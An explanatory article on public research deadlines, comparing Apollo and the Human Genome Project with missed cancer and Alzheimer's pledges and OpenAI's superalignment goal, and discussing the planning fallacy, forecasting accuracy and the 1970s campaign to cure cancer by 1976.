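# Public deadlines in research missions and the cost of missing them

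## What a public research deadline is

A public research deadline is a promise to people outside the organization doing the work that a stated result will exist by a stated date. Governments, charities and companies have made them. In 1970 the US Congress resolved that the country should conquer cancer by 1976, the bicentennial of American independence. In 2023 the AI company OpenAI gave itself four years to solve superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to follow human intent when they are much smarter than people.

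People who set these dates usually want something from their audience, most often money or recruits. A date makes a distant hope look like a plan and gives a legislator or donor a reason to act this year. It is also the part of the promise that outsiders can most easily show to be false, since anyone can tell when 1976 is over, even if scientists still disagree about whether a disease counts as conquered. In his speech asking Congress to pay for a Moon landing, which NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon* reprints, President John F. Kennedy conceded that the country took an extra risk by acting "in full view of the world," and added that the same risk would raise its standing if it succeeded. The dispute over research deadlines is about whether they mobilize effort or mainly damage credibility and distort research.

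### The parts of a deadline

A complete public deadline has five parts: a result, a date, a measure of success, a pledge of resources (money, staff or computing power), and somebody who judges the outcome. Kennedy's speech of May 25, 1961 covered nearly all of these. The result was landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely, and the date was the end of the decade. Kennedy said his space proposals would cost $531 million in the 1962 fiscal year and an estimated seven to nine billion dollars more over the next five years. He didn't need to specify a measure of success, because it would be obvious whether the astronauts had returned from the Moon, and anyone with a television could judge the outcome.

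Most public research promises leave some terms undefined. The cancer resolution, whose original text appears in Rettig's history *Cancer Crusade*, called for the "conquest" of the disease and the "funds necessary," but gave no test for conquest and no dollar figure. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) was more explicit. It pledged 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date, and explained in a footnote that a solution would have to come with evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. This makes the community's agreement the test of success, so nobody can check the result without finding out what the community thinks. A person familiar with the team also told Fortune (2024) that the company never made clear whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year.

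A deadline commits someone to achieving a result by a date, whereas a forecast only states what someone expects. A forecaster can attach a probability and move the date when the evidence changes without breaking a promise. An aspiration expresses a hope, with either no date or a date that nobody has undertaken to meet. People who make promises often blur these distinctions. In 2003 Andrew von Eschenbach, then director of the US National Cancer Institute, called eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015 a "challenge goal," as The Cancer Letter's *The False Allure of The Cancer Cure* recounts. Such a label allows the speaker to say later that nobody promised anything. What the speaker asked of the audience is a better guide than the label. If people gave money, votes or years of their careers because of the date, it worked as a deadline.

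### Apollo

Kennedy chose his goal under pressure. Six weeks earlier, the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had become the first human in space, and the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had followed within days. By NASA's account, Kennedy wanted a program in which the United States had a strong chance of beating the Soviet Union, and his advisers persuaded him that a Moon landing was one. It still looked risky at the time. Haigh (2019), in *Hey Google, What's a Moonshot?*, points out that NASA had 15 minutes of human spaceflight behind it and had not decided whether to launch the spacecraft whole or assemble it in orbit.

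NASA's managers worked backward from the landing. They determined when thousands of subsystems had to be ready for testing, then when engineers had to design and order them. Earlier flights each handled one part of the problem. The Gemini missions rehearsed spacewalks and rendezvous in orbit, and Apollo 8 carried a crew around the Moon and back. When two methods would work, NASA chose the better-proven and more expensive one. Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon on July 20, 1969, more than five months before the decade ended, and the crew came home safely.

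Schedule pressure may also have contributed to the deaths of the three Apollo 1 astronauts, who were killed by a fire during a ground test in January 1967. NASA then stopped crewed flights for 20 months. A review found a flawed escape system, poor wiring and a cabin filled with pure oxygen. Gene Kranz, a mission controller, told his team afterward that they had been "too gung-ho about the schedule" and had shut out problems they saw every day. Because Kranz was there, his account is strong testimony that the deadline suppressed warnings, but it cannot establish that a slower program would have caught the faults.

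The Planetary Society's *Project Apollo Program Obligations* (2022) puts direct spending on Apollo between 1960 and 1973 at $25.8 billion, before adjusting for inflation. The same group's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* gives a figure of about $290 billion in 2025 dollars up to the first landing. NASA's share of the federal budget peaked at roughly 4.4% in 1966, according to CBS News' *Apollo 11*.

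Campaigners for other causes soon borrowed the example. In 1968, before anyone had landed on the Moon, the physician Solomon Garb published a book urging the country to make a cancer cure a national goal, on the model of the space program. President Richard Nixon compared the fight against cancer to the Moon landing in his State of the Union address of January 1971, and President Barack Obama did so again in 2016. Aberlin's *Shooting for the Moon* sets the two presidents' words side by side. Google's parent company has a division that calls itself a "moonshot factory."

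### Discovery goals and delivery goals

The comparison with Apollo is weakest on what people knew at the start. People can reach a delivery goal by building or distributing what they already understand in principle. A discovery goal needs knowledge that nobody yet has, such as how to cure a disease or prove that a machine is safe. Apollo was a delivery goal. According to NASA's *Managing the Moon Program*, James Webb, who ran NASA for most of the program, often said that the technical challenges were daunting but within grasp, and that managing the skills to meet them was harder.

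In Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?*, Craig Thompson, then the cancer center's president, argues that NASA had all the physics it needed when it planned the missions, whereas cancer researchers do not understand enough of the basic science to engineer a solution. According to the history site Bunk, Sol Spiegelman, who directed Columbia University's cancer institute, likened the cancer campaign of the early 1970s to attempting a Moon landing without knowing Newton's laws of gravity.

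The manager of a delivery project can draw up a schedule by listing the steps and working backward through them. Such projects still overrun, partly because of the planning fallacy (the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take, even when similar ones are known to have overrun), but the manager can at least see which step is late. When one of the steps is to find out something unknown, the manager cannot make such a list. Haigh concludes that nobody can plan a schedule around fundamental breakthroughs, because these do not happen on a fixed timescale. Extra money also helps less with research. Kennedy proposed developing liquid- and solid-fuel boosters side by side until it was clear which was better, which is sensible when engineers have good reason to think at least one design will fly. A research director who funds ten theories of a disease has no assurance that any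 of them is right.

The line between the two kinds of goal is blurry. The economist Mariana Mazzucato notes that Apollo would have failed without new materials, so its engineers had to make some discoveries (Mazzucato 2018, *Mission-Oriented Research & Innovation in the European Union*). The distinction depends on how many of the steps experts could have written down on the day of the promise. By that standard, superintelligence alignment is a discovery goal, because OpenAI said in its announcement that it needed scientific and technical breakthroughs, though it also called the problem tractable.

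Apollo was also an unusual government program. Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012), in *Public R&D and social challenges*, observe that it aimed at one technical capability and could end once that was achieved, and that the agency paying for the technology was also its user. Most of today's large problems need sustained work by many parties, and companies or households that paid for little of the research will decide whether to adopt the resulting technology. The three economists favor mission programs if the design suits the problem, but they think Apollo is the wrong one to copy.

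### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project, an international effort to read the three billion letters of human DNA, met its public deadline. When it began in 1990, Congress was told that it would cost about $3 billion in 1991 dollars and finish by the end of 2005, which many scientists doubted. *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), from NHGRI, the institute that led the American side, announced completion on April 14, 2003, two and a half years early and at a cost of $2.7 billion.

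Sequencing the human genome was also largely a delivery goal, because researchers knew what they were looking for and could measure progress by the number of DNA letters sequenced. According to the US Energy Department's *Human Genome Research*, the technology available shortly after 1990 could have done the job, but it would have been unacceptably expensive and slow. Researchers therefore spent much of the early period making mapping and sequencing 10 to 20 times more efficient.

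Whether the consortium met its deadline depended on how it defined success. It called a sequence "finished" when it had fewer than one error per 10,000 letters and no gaps other than those that the technology of the time could not reliably close. The 2003 sequence met that standard, covering about 99% of the gene-containing regions and leaving just under 400 gaps. It would have failed a standard that required every letter. The consortium's standard was probably not invented at the end as an excuse, since a team had already met it for one chromosome in 1999, years before the deadline.

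It is less clear that the deadlines caused these successes. Project leaders brought the Human Genome Project's target forward to the end of 2003 in *New goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project* (1998), and *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* reports a common suspicion that they were responding to private companies promising a sequence by that same year. Apollo was also competing with the Soviet Union. Both projects had a deadline and a rival pushing them to move faster, and we can't tell from the outcome alone how much each contributed.

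### Why mission policy asks for a date

Some policymakers now require dates on principle. Under mission-oriented innovation policy, governments direct research and investment at a specific problem instead of picking an industry or a technology. In her 2018 recommendations to the European Commission, Mazzucato set five criteria for a mission. It should be bold and matter to a wide public, have a clear direction (targeted, measurable and "time-bound"), be ambitious but realistic, involve many disciplines and sectors, and leave room for several competing solutions. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises on economic policy, also includes "time bound and measurable" in its definition.

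Mazzucato's reason for the date is accountability. Without a specific target and a time limit, nobody can determine whether a mission has succeeded or measure its progress. Projects also have intermediate milestones before the final date. Funders release money in stages as projects reach these milestones, can add to the budget where a little more might be enough for success, and can end a mission if the indicators keep showing that its goal is out of reach. She also expects published progress data to maintain a sense of urgency. Much of this would work equally well with dates agreed privately between a funder and its researchers, but announcing the dates also puts at stake the reputation of whoever promised to meet them.

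Discovery goals fit this scheme badly. Mazzucato wants an objective to be feasible, at least in theory, within the time allowed, and nobody can establish that for a cure whose mechanism is unknown. She would also treat a mission that misses its objective as at least partly successful if it produced wide benefits elsewhere. Science|Business reported the same view from a conference, where the example was an Alzheimer's mission that finds no cure. The view has some merit, since Apollo's demand for microchips helped bring the price of a chip down from around $1,000 to about $20, by Haigh's figures. But if unplanned benefits can make up for a missed objective, the deadline no longer separates success from failure, unless whoever sets it says in advance which benefits would count.

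### Where later deadlines stand

Seven later promises, six about disease and one about AI, stood as follows in December 2026.

| Promise | Year promised | Date due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquer cancer (US Congress) | 1970 | 1976 | Missed |
| Eliminate suffering and death from cancer (National Cancer Institute) | 2003 | 2015 | Missed |
| End breast cancer (National Breast Cancer Coalition, an advocacy group) | 2010 | January 2020 | Missed |
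| Prevent and effectively treat Alzheimer's disease (US national plan) | 2012 | 2025 | Missed; new drugs modestly slow early decline |
| Make a decade's worth of progress against cancer in five years (first Cancer Moonshot) | 2016 | 2021 | Date passed; the promise had no numerical test |
| Cut the age-adjusted cancer death rate by at least half in 25 years (second Cancer Moonshot) | 2022 | 2047 | Not yet due |
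| Solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment (OpenAI) | July 2023 | July 2027 | Not yet due; OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 |

The age-adjusted death rate is the number of deaths per 100,000 people, recalculated for a fixed mix of ages so that an aging population does not distort comparisons between years. A target for this rate is partly a delivery goal, because doctors and governments can lower the rate by giving more people the help that already exists, such as screening and support for quitting smoking.

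Whether the 2012 Alzheimer's goal was missed is a matter of judgment. The National Institute on Aging (NIA) records the goal as to "prevent and effectively treat" the disease. *Alzheimer's Is No Longer an Untreatable Disease, Major Report Concludes. Here's Why* (Cassella, 2026) describes drugs that modestly slow decline in early Alzheimer's and growing evidence that people could delay or prevent some dementia by reducing their risks. An optimist could call this a start on both prevention and treatment, but few patients would call the disease effectively treated. Official documents also differ on whether the date still applies. GAO, Congress's audit office, gives no date when it lists the goal from the 2025 plan, while Lamont and Okafor of the health department still give the date as 2025 in slides on the plan's next update. GAO has recommended that the department set near-term goals with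 performance measures, numerical targets and time frames, and the department neither agreed nor disagreed.

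## How dates are chosen and why research often overruns them

Sponsors usually choose a date in one of four ways. They may take it from an anniversary or the political calendar, as Congress did when it tied the conquest of cancer to the bicentennial. They may extend a trend, as with the 2047 target for halving the US cancer death rate, which continues a decline that began decades earlier. They may work back from when the result will be needed, as OpenAI did when it set a four-year goal after concluding that superintelligence could arrive within the decade. Or they may pick a round number, as the National Breast Cancer Coalition did in 2010 when it set the start of 2020 as the deadline for ending breast cancer.

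Of these, only a trend shows how fast the work is going. Working back from a need shows how soon an answer would be useful, but urgency does not make a problem easier. Sponsors who choose a date this way still have to ask researchers whether they can meet it, and the date may already influence what the researchers say.

Psychologists call this effect anchoring. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' member countries were African. The median guess was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. In another experiment, real estate brokers' valuations of a house followed a listing price that the experimenters had altered at random, though the brokers insisted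 that the price had made no difference.

### The planning fallacy

Researchers who pick their own dates also tend to pick them too early. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) traces the planning fallacy to the fact that most people rely on the details of the project at hand rather than on how similar projects turned out. They imagine the materials arriving, the workers turning up and the weather holding. Each possible disruption is unlikely, but there are many of them. If a project faces ten independent hazards, each with a 10% chance of occurring, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will occur.

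Adding a safety margin seldom solves the problem, because people set the margin by adjusting the original estimate, and they adjust it too little. Eurotunnel, the company behind the Channel Tunnel, told investors in 1987 that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for the unforeseen, but the tunnel cost twice the forecast.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured the error on work that mattered to the people doing it. They telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were in the final semester of an honors thesis course. Each student gave a best estimate of when they would submit, along with the dates they would expect if everything went as well or as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator then recorded when each thesis came in.

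On average, the students expected to need another 33.9 days and took 55.5. Only 29.7% finished by their best estimate, and fewer than half finished by the date they had given for the worst case. These averages understate the delay because they leave out four students who still had not submitted two semesters later. Students who expected to take longer generally did (the correlation was 0.77), but most of the estimates were too early.

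A later experiment in the same paper suggests why. Students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment, and 71% of their thoughts were plans for doing it. About 7% were about past experience, and 3% were about things that might go wrong.

These numbers do not carry over to a cancer program, because the thesis writers were weeks from the end of a familiar kind of task and had no funders to impress. Still, they ran late without political pressure or a major scientific surprise, which makes the result more telling. Technical novelty seems to make matters worse. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite a RAND study of 44 pioneering chemical plants whose construction cost more than twice the initial estimates. A year after start-up, about half of the plants were still producing less than 75% of their intended output.

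### Forecasting from similar projects

The standard remedy is to set the plan aside and ask how long similar projects usually take. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, describes a procedure for this, called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster picks a group of past projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison, then works out how widely their results varied and places the new project within that range.

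Flyvbjerg gives an example from Daniel Kahneman, who belonged to a team writing a new high school curriculum in Israel. The team's members guessed that they would need between 18 and 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He also thought his own team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

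The British government has applied the method to transport projects since 2004. A funder willing to accept a 50% risk of going over budget adds 15% to the estimated cost of a road and 40% to that of a railway. A funder that will accept only a 20% risk adds 32% for a road. A research funder could adjust completion dates in the same way if it kept records of how late earlier projects had been.

For discovery goals, however, there may be nothing suitable to compare with. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of an effective cure for leukemia as an example of a prediction for which little or no such evidence exists. As a partial solution, they suggested comparing how far projects overran their budgets, because unrealistic planning affects projects that otherwise have little in common. A sponsor of a cure could likewise check how earlier sponsors' promises turned out. Four prominent American deadlines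 for defeating a disease passed between 1976 and 2025, all without the promised result, though the Alzheimer's case is arguable. These cases are too few to give a probability, but they are a reason to be wary of similar promises.

Even a good comparison with past work corrects only part of the error. In another experiment by Buehler and colleagues, some students had to connect their past record to a new assignment before predicting when they would finish it. Of these students, 60% finished by the time they predicted, compared with 29% of those who weren't asked to make the connection. Their predictions were no longer too early on average, because late predictions balanced early ones, but the typical error was just as large as before.

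### Honest optimism and strategic understatement

Some planners deliberately quote too little time or money to get a project approved. This is strategic understatement, which Flyvbjerg calls strategic misrepresentation. To win approval for the Sydney Opera House, Joe Cahill, the premier of New South Wales, publicized a budget of 7 million Australian dollars. He started construction before an election so that no successor could stop it. The building opened in 1973, ten years late, at a cost of 102 million.

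An honest optimist and a strategist may announce the same date, so the date alone doesn't show which of them chose it. To tell them apart, Flyvbjerg and colleagues look at what planners stand to gain from a false estimate and how much chance they have had to learn from earlier ones. A third of entrepreneurs think success is certain, though more than 80% of such ventures fail. This looks like honest error, because entrepreneurs who own most of their company gain little by fooling themselves. Computer game companies release titles often enough to learn how long the work takes, but they keep announcing dates they miss, which the researchers attribute to a wish to take sales from competitors.

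Their best evidence comes from transport. Promoters of railways typically compete for discretionary grants, while road builders tend to receive block funding and have less reason to make any one project look good. In Flyvbjerg's data, railways cost an average of 44.7% more than forecast and roads 20.4% more. A study of the traffic forecasts for 234 projects listed "deliberately slanted forecasts" as a main cause of error in 25% of rail projects and no road projects. This fits the idea that competition for money encourages deception, but road builders also get more practice, which may explain some of the difference.

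Flyvbjerg adds that cost forecasts did not improve over 70 years, which he takes as evidence that poor data and models are not the main cause. That finding doesn't show whether forecasters were lying or optimistic, since people can remain prone to the planning fallacy despite experience. Some researchers reject both explanations. Forster (2018) reports in *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* that Peter Love considers them overplayed and accuses Flyvbjerg of having "fooled many people."

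Private estimates would be better evidence. One British planner told interviewers, "You will often as a planner know the real costs." For a research deadline, the equivalent would be a memo from the same period giving a later date than the public announcement. A sponsor could also ask its scientists for anonymous estimates and reward accuracy. If their estimates were much later than the announced date, somebody was probably understating the time, but if they matched it, the optimism was probably sincere. Buehler and colleagues ran a simple version of this test by telling some students that their predictions would be checked against the results. Those students were as overoptimistic as the rest, so they were probably not just trying to look good.

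Mistaken optimism and deliberate optimism need different remedies. Flyvbjerg's *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) recommends reference-class forecasting to managers who want accurate estimates, but managers who use optimism to get a project started have no reason to adopt it. Flyvbjerg and colleagues propose making these managers share the cost of overruns. That is hard to arrange for long-term research targets, because the people who set them have often left their posts before the deadline. President Joe Biden, for example, announced a target of halving cancer deaths by 2047, 22 years after he left office.

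### Several breakthroughs in a row

Even unbiased planners would find it hard to set dates for discovery goals. Suppose a result needs several breakthroughs, and researchers can't start on one until they have made the previous one. Suppose also that each takes two years on average, with exponentially distributed waiting times, so the chance of a breakthrough in the next month is the same however long researchers have been searching.

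Let *n* be the number of breakthroughs, *m* the average wait for each, *T* the time until the deadline, and *x* = *T*/*m*. The chance of finishing on time is:

P = 1 − e^(−x) × [1 + x + x²/2! + … + x^(n−1)/(n−1)!]

The part after the minus sign is the chance that fewer than *n* breakthroughs arrive before the deadline. With four years available and an average wait of two years per breakthrough, *x* is 2. For three breakthroughs, the bracket is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. Since e^(−2) is about 0.1353, the chance of success is 1 − 0.677, or about 32%.

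| Breakthroughs needed | Chance within four years, at two years each | Chance within four years, at one year each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 98% |
| 2 | 59% | 91% |
| 3 | 32% | 76% |
| 4 | 14% | 57% |

A project that needs three breakthroughs will take six years on average. To have a 90% chance of meeting its deadline, the team would have to ask for about ten and a half years, which few sponsors would want to announce. The right-hand column supports making a large resource pledge, since doubling the pace raises the chance of achieving three breakthroughs on time from 32% to 76%, but doubling the budget may not double the pace.

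The formula leaves out several things that slow research. A team may need a step that nobody foresaw. If it expects to need three breakthroughs but actually needs four, its chance of meeting the deadline is 14%, not 32%. The formula also assumes that every breakthrough will come eventually, but some may be impossible. If each of the three has only a 90% chance of being possible, the 32% falls to about 24%. Finally, money can't speed up some steps, such as a trial that must follow patients for five years to see whether they relapse. Doubling the pace of all three steps would raise the chance to 76%, but doubling the pace of only two would raise it to 59%.

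Other omissions make the formula too pessimistic. If separate teams could pursue all three breakthroughs at once, the chance of achieving them all within four years would be about 65%. There may also be more than one way to reach the goal. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) contains a warning to forecasters that showing how one version of a technology will fail does not rule out the others, including those nobody has imagined. With two independent routes, each needing three breakthroughs in sequence, the chance that at least one succeeds in time is 54%. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying an overconfident plan than for predicting what a whole field will achieve.

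### How often dated forecasts come true

Studies of past technology forecasts report very different success rates, largely because they define success differently. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) summarizes one of the stricter tests, a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues. A forecast passed if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year, so a ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years. About 38% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead passed, compared with 14% of longer ones.

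In their own study, Kott and Perconti examined 81 forecasts, made in the 1990s, of military technology in 2020. The forecasts scored 0.76 out of 1 on average, but this test was much more lenient about timing. Army scientists gave full credit if the technology would exist anywhere in the world by 2020, even as a tested prototype, and some credit if it partly matched the description. A technology that arrived 15 years early counted as a success. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication scored 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. An earlier study found a similar gap and suggested that computing had steady trends for forecasters to extend, which gives some support to choosing dates by extending trends.

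Japan has the longest continuous record. Every five years or so since 1971, its government has asked experts when various advances will arrive, then shown them the group's answers and let them revise their own. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that about 70% of the advances listed between 1971 and 1992 had at least partly arrived by 2009. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) shows that only 10% of the items in the 1992 survey had fully arrived nearly 20 years later, while another 58% had partly arrived. The same institute's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) again found a rate of about 70% for surveys from the 1990s.

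The 2009 assessors did not compare predicted years with actual ones, so their 70% figure mainly shows that experts can predict which advances will come. For more than 30 years, however, experts predicted that a practical way to prevent cancer from spreading through the body was roughly 15 to 20 years away. In 1977 they expected it by 1993. In 1992 they expected it by 2007 or 2011, depending on the panel. In the survey completed in 2010, they expected it in 2023, with general clinical use in 2032.

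But some medical advances came earlier than the Japanese experts had predicted. Of 46 life science advances they had expected after 2010, 29 had at least partly arrived by the end of 2009. In a survey carried out just before scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in February 1997, the experts predicted that livestock would be cloned from body cells in 2015. Yokoo points out that taking the middle answer can hide a well-informed minority.

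More recent forecasts also missed in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored 38 questions that experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) answered in 2022. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen. The experts expected it to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. On these questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

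It is unclear how far any of this applies to longer periods. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found it hard to learn much from old long-range forecasts, partly because many were too vague to score. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports that staff at the funder Open Philanthropy were no less accurate over longer horizons, but they usually scored their own predictions.

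None of these studies measured the accuracy of public deadlines. A sponsor has more reason to exaggerate than a forecaster does, but also has money and staff to make the prediction come true.

### Dates that nobody expects to meet

Someone who accepts all this evidence might still defend an early deadline. If a four-year deadline gets a team to finish in six years instead of eight, the public gets the results two years sooner, even though the team misses the deadline. On this view, an early deadline should be judged by how much it speeds up the work.

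A little evidence from Buehler and colleagues suggests that outside deadlines hold people to a schedule better than their own intentions do. In one experiment, they gave students a computer assignment that took about an hour and randomly set the deadline at one week or two. Students with one week finished after 4.3 days on average, and those with two weeks after 9.1. In another experiment, 81% of students who had an outside deadline for an academic project met it, while only 39% finished by the time they had predicted.

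But these students already knew how to do their assignments, and those with the computer task would lose course credit if they were late. A date that everyone privately expects to miss may do much less to speed up work. A sponsor can honestly set an ambitious date by telling funders that it is a stretch and giving the odds of meeting it, so they can decide whether the risk is worth funding. A sponsor who expects to miss the date but presents it as a realistic plan is practicing strategic understatement, even if the date does make researchers work faster.

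## How a date raises money: curing cancer by 1976

Mary Lasker, a New York philanthropist and the widow of an advertising executive, knew how to get research money out of Congress long before anyone promised a cure for cancer by 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars*, the National Cancer Institute's annual appropriation grew from $1.75 million in 1946 to $110 million in 1961, while she and her allies were lobbying for it. She worked mainly through powerful friends, especially the two committee chairmen who controlled health spending, Representative John Fogarty and Senator Lister Hill.

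By 1969 both men had left Congress, and Richard Nixon had replaced Lasker's friend Lyndon Johnson in the White House. The cancer institute's funding fell from $183.4 million in fiscal 1968 to $181.5 million in 1970, according to its parent federal agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Prices rose over the same period, and Lasker needed a new way to raise money.

### Choosing the bicentennial

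Lasker read Garb's 1968 book calling for a national effort to cure cancer and gave copies to her friends. She also wrote a memo titled *Need for a Commission on the Conquest of Cancer as a National Goal by 1976*. In 1969 she and her associates formed the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer, which ran a full-page newspaper advertisement on December 9 under the headline "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer."

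Luke Quinn, a retired air force colonel who lobbied for Lasker, wrote the advertisement. He quoted Sidney Farber, a pioneer of drug treatment for childhood leukemia, as saying, "We are so close to a cure for cancer." Farber believed the country lacked only the will and the kind of money and planning that had gone into the Moon landing. Farber gave no year, but Quinn added one by asking, "Why don't we try to conquer cancer by America's 200th birthday?"

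The advertisement appeared in the month when the White House settles its budget request, and Quinn addressed Nixon as a man agonizing over the budget. A near date makes such an appeal more urgent. A president can hold research spending flat for a year without any obvious loss if a cure is expected at some unknown time, but if the cure is due in 1976, that year is one of the six that remain.

*Cancer Crusade* (Rettig) traces two routes by which Lasker's circle brought the date to Congress. In one, Quinn asked a friend, Representative John Rooney, to introduce a resolution. Rooney was one of the most feared budget cutters in Congress, so his support carried weight. His March 1970 resolution called the conquest of cancer "a national crusade to be accomplished by 1976" in honor of the bicentennial. Both houses unanimously adopted a slightly amended version. The amendment kept the date, since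 *Federal Support of Cancer Research* (McKenzie, 1971), a report written for Congress a few months later, describes the adopted resolution as having the same goal and year.

The resolution expressed an opinion and did not itself provide money. Rettig observes that nobody in Congress, the cancer institute or the American Cancer Society called the date preposterous. They could all benefit from it without having to answer for it.

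Lasker persuaded Senator Ralph Yarborough, who chaired the committee responsible for health, to set up a panel of outside advisers. Yarborough remembered experts testifying that a billion dollars a year would reveal the cause and cure of cancer within a decade, and he wanted to secure that money. He told the Senate that the panel would recommend how to cure the major forms of cancer by 1976. In his formal resolution he was more cautious, asking how to achieve success "at the earliest possible time," according to the report of the National Panel of Consultants on the Conquest of Cancer.

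### From a resolution to a law

The panel had 26 members, divided between medical experts and laypeople. Lasker and her allies put several Republican businessmen on it so that the Nixon administration would find its advice harder to reject. Benno Schmidt, who ran a New York investment firm, became chairman. Another member, the drug company executive Elmer Bobst, was one of Nixon's closest friends.

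Yarborough opened the first meeting by suggesting that conquering cancer by 1976 would be a fitting tribute to the bicentennial. The panel's December 1970 report did not repeat that goal, but 1976 reappeared in its budget. The members proposed raising the institute's funding from $230 million to $400 million in fiscal 1972, then adding $100 million to $150 million a year until it reached between $800 million and $1 billion in fiscal 1976. Rettig says they arrived at these figures less by analysis than by choosing suitable round numbers. The panel also wanted to take the institute out of NIH and make it an independent agency like NASA.

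Schmidt, Bobst and other Republicans on the panel then lobbied the White House. Nixon's budget officials had been planning another lean year for medical research. But the president's staff knew that Senator Edward Kennedy, a possible opponent in the 1972 election, was about to introduce a bill based on the panel's report, and they did not want him to take the lead on such a popular cause. When the White House asked NIH how it might use an additional $50 million to $100 million, NIH officials tentatively planned to give cancer about $20 million. Nixon asked for the full $100 million for cancer and announced the request in his State of the Union address on January 22, 1971.

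In April, the advice columnist Ann Landers, a friend of Lasker's, urged her readers to contact their representatives. About a quarter of a million did, according to the documentary producer Retro Report. Three weeks after the column, Nixon proposed a cancer program that would remain inside NIH but have its own budget and a director who answered to him. The Senate approved a compromise by 79 votes to 1 in July, and the House passed its own bill by 350 to 5 in November.

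Nixon signed the National Cancer Act on December 23, 1971. The National Cancer Institute stayed within NIH, but the president would appoint its director, and its budget request would go directly to the White House.

### Who promised a cure by 1976

The campaigners and their allies in Congress named the year. Neither the panel nor the president adopted it as a deadline for a cure.

| Source | Time | Goal | Date for achieving it |
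|---|---|---|---|
| Lasker's memo | Undated | Conquest of cancer | 1976 |
| Citizens Committee advertisement | December 1969 | Conquest of cancer | 1976, posed as a question |
| Yarborough's speech to the Senate | March 1970 | Cures for the major forms of cancer | 1976 |
| Senate resolution creating the panel | April 1970 | Success in treating and curing cancer | "Earliest possible time" |
| Rooney's resolution | 1970 | Conquest of cancer | 1976 |
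| Panel of Consultants | December 1970 | Conquest of cancer | "Earliest possible time" |
| Nixon | January to May 1971 | A cure for cancer | None |
| National Cancer Act | December 1971 | An expanded national cancer program | None |

Nixon's comparison with the Moon landing encouraged high expectations. But in February 1971 he told Congress that a country often cannot force breakthroughs in medical research, however much it spends. In his *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program* that May, he asked the public to put on "the armor of patience" for "a waiting period of unknown and possibly anguishing duration." His surgeon general, Jesse Steinfeld, had described the waiting period in the same words to a Senate subcommittee in March.

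In the text published by the National Cancer Institute, the Act's funding section authorized $400 million for fiscal year 1972, $500 million for 1973 and $600 million for 1974. An authorization is a ceiling, and Congress still had to appropriate the money each year.

Some people close to the program later said that no informed person had believed cancer would be cured by 1976. The bluntest was Vincent DeVita, who directed the institute from 1980 to 1988. In *The Impact of the National Cancer Act* (1991), a volume of recollections by people who had shaped or run the program, he describes the year as "an attractive end point to lay advocates" and says that it was too optimistic and "everyone knew that." If he is right, the date was a strategic understatement of the time needed.

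DeVita was writing 20 years later, when it was easy to see that the date had been wrong, so statements from 1971 are better evidence. In February of that year, Nixon's science adviser, Edward David, told medical school leaders that results might take 10, 20 or even 50 years. The White House therefore had good reason to doubt the 1976 date before the Act passed. The campaigners may have been sincere, though. James Holland, a cancer researcher on the panel, told Retro Report that Lasker almost exploded when he said the field needed more basic science. She replied that people needed medicine.

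Few members of the public would have followed these differences. Many people expected a cure within five years, according to KFF Health News' *The War on Cancer at 50* (2021). Officials who had never promised a cure by 1976 later had to defend the program against that expectation.

### What scientists objected to

Scientists objected mainly to the proposed independent agency. James Shannon, a former director of NIH, feared that removing the cancer institute would break up the rest of NIH and leave "uncritical zealots" and advertising experts to set priorities. Medical schools and scientific societies argued that discoveries about cancer often came from other fields, such as virology and immunology, and that separating cancer research from those fields would slow the work.

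The campaign's critics had less reason to attack its demand for money. The Association of American Medical Colleges endorsed an effort on the scale the panel wanted, as long as it stayed inside NIH. NIH director Robert Marston also favored more cancer research, but he warned that doubling spending in one year would overload laboratories and expert staff.

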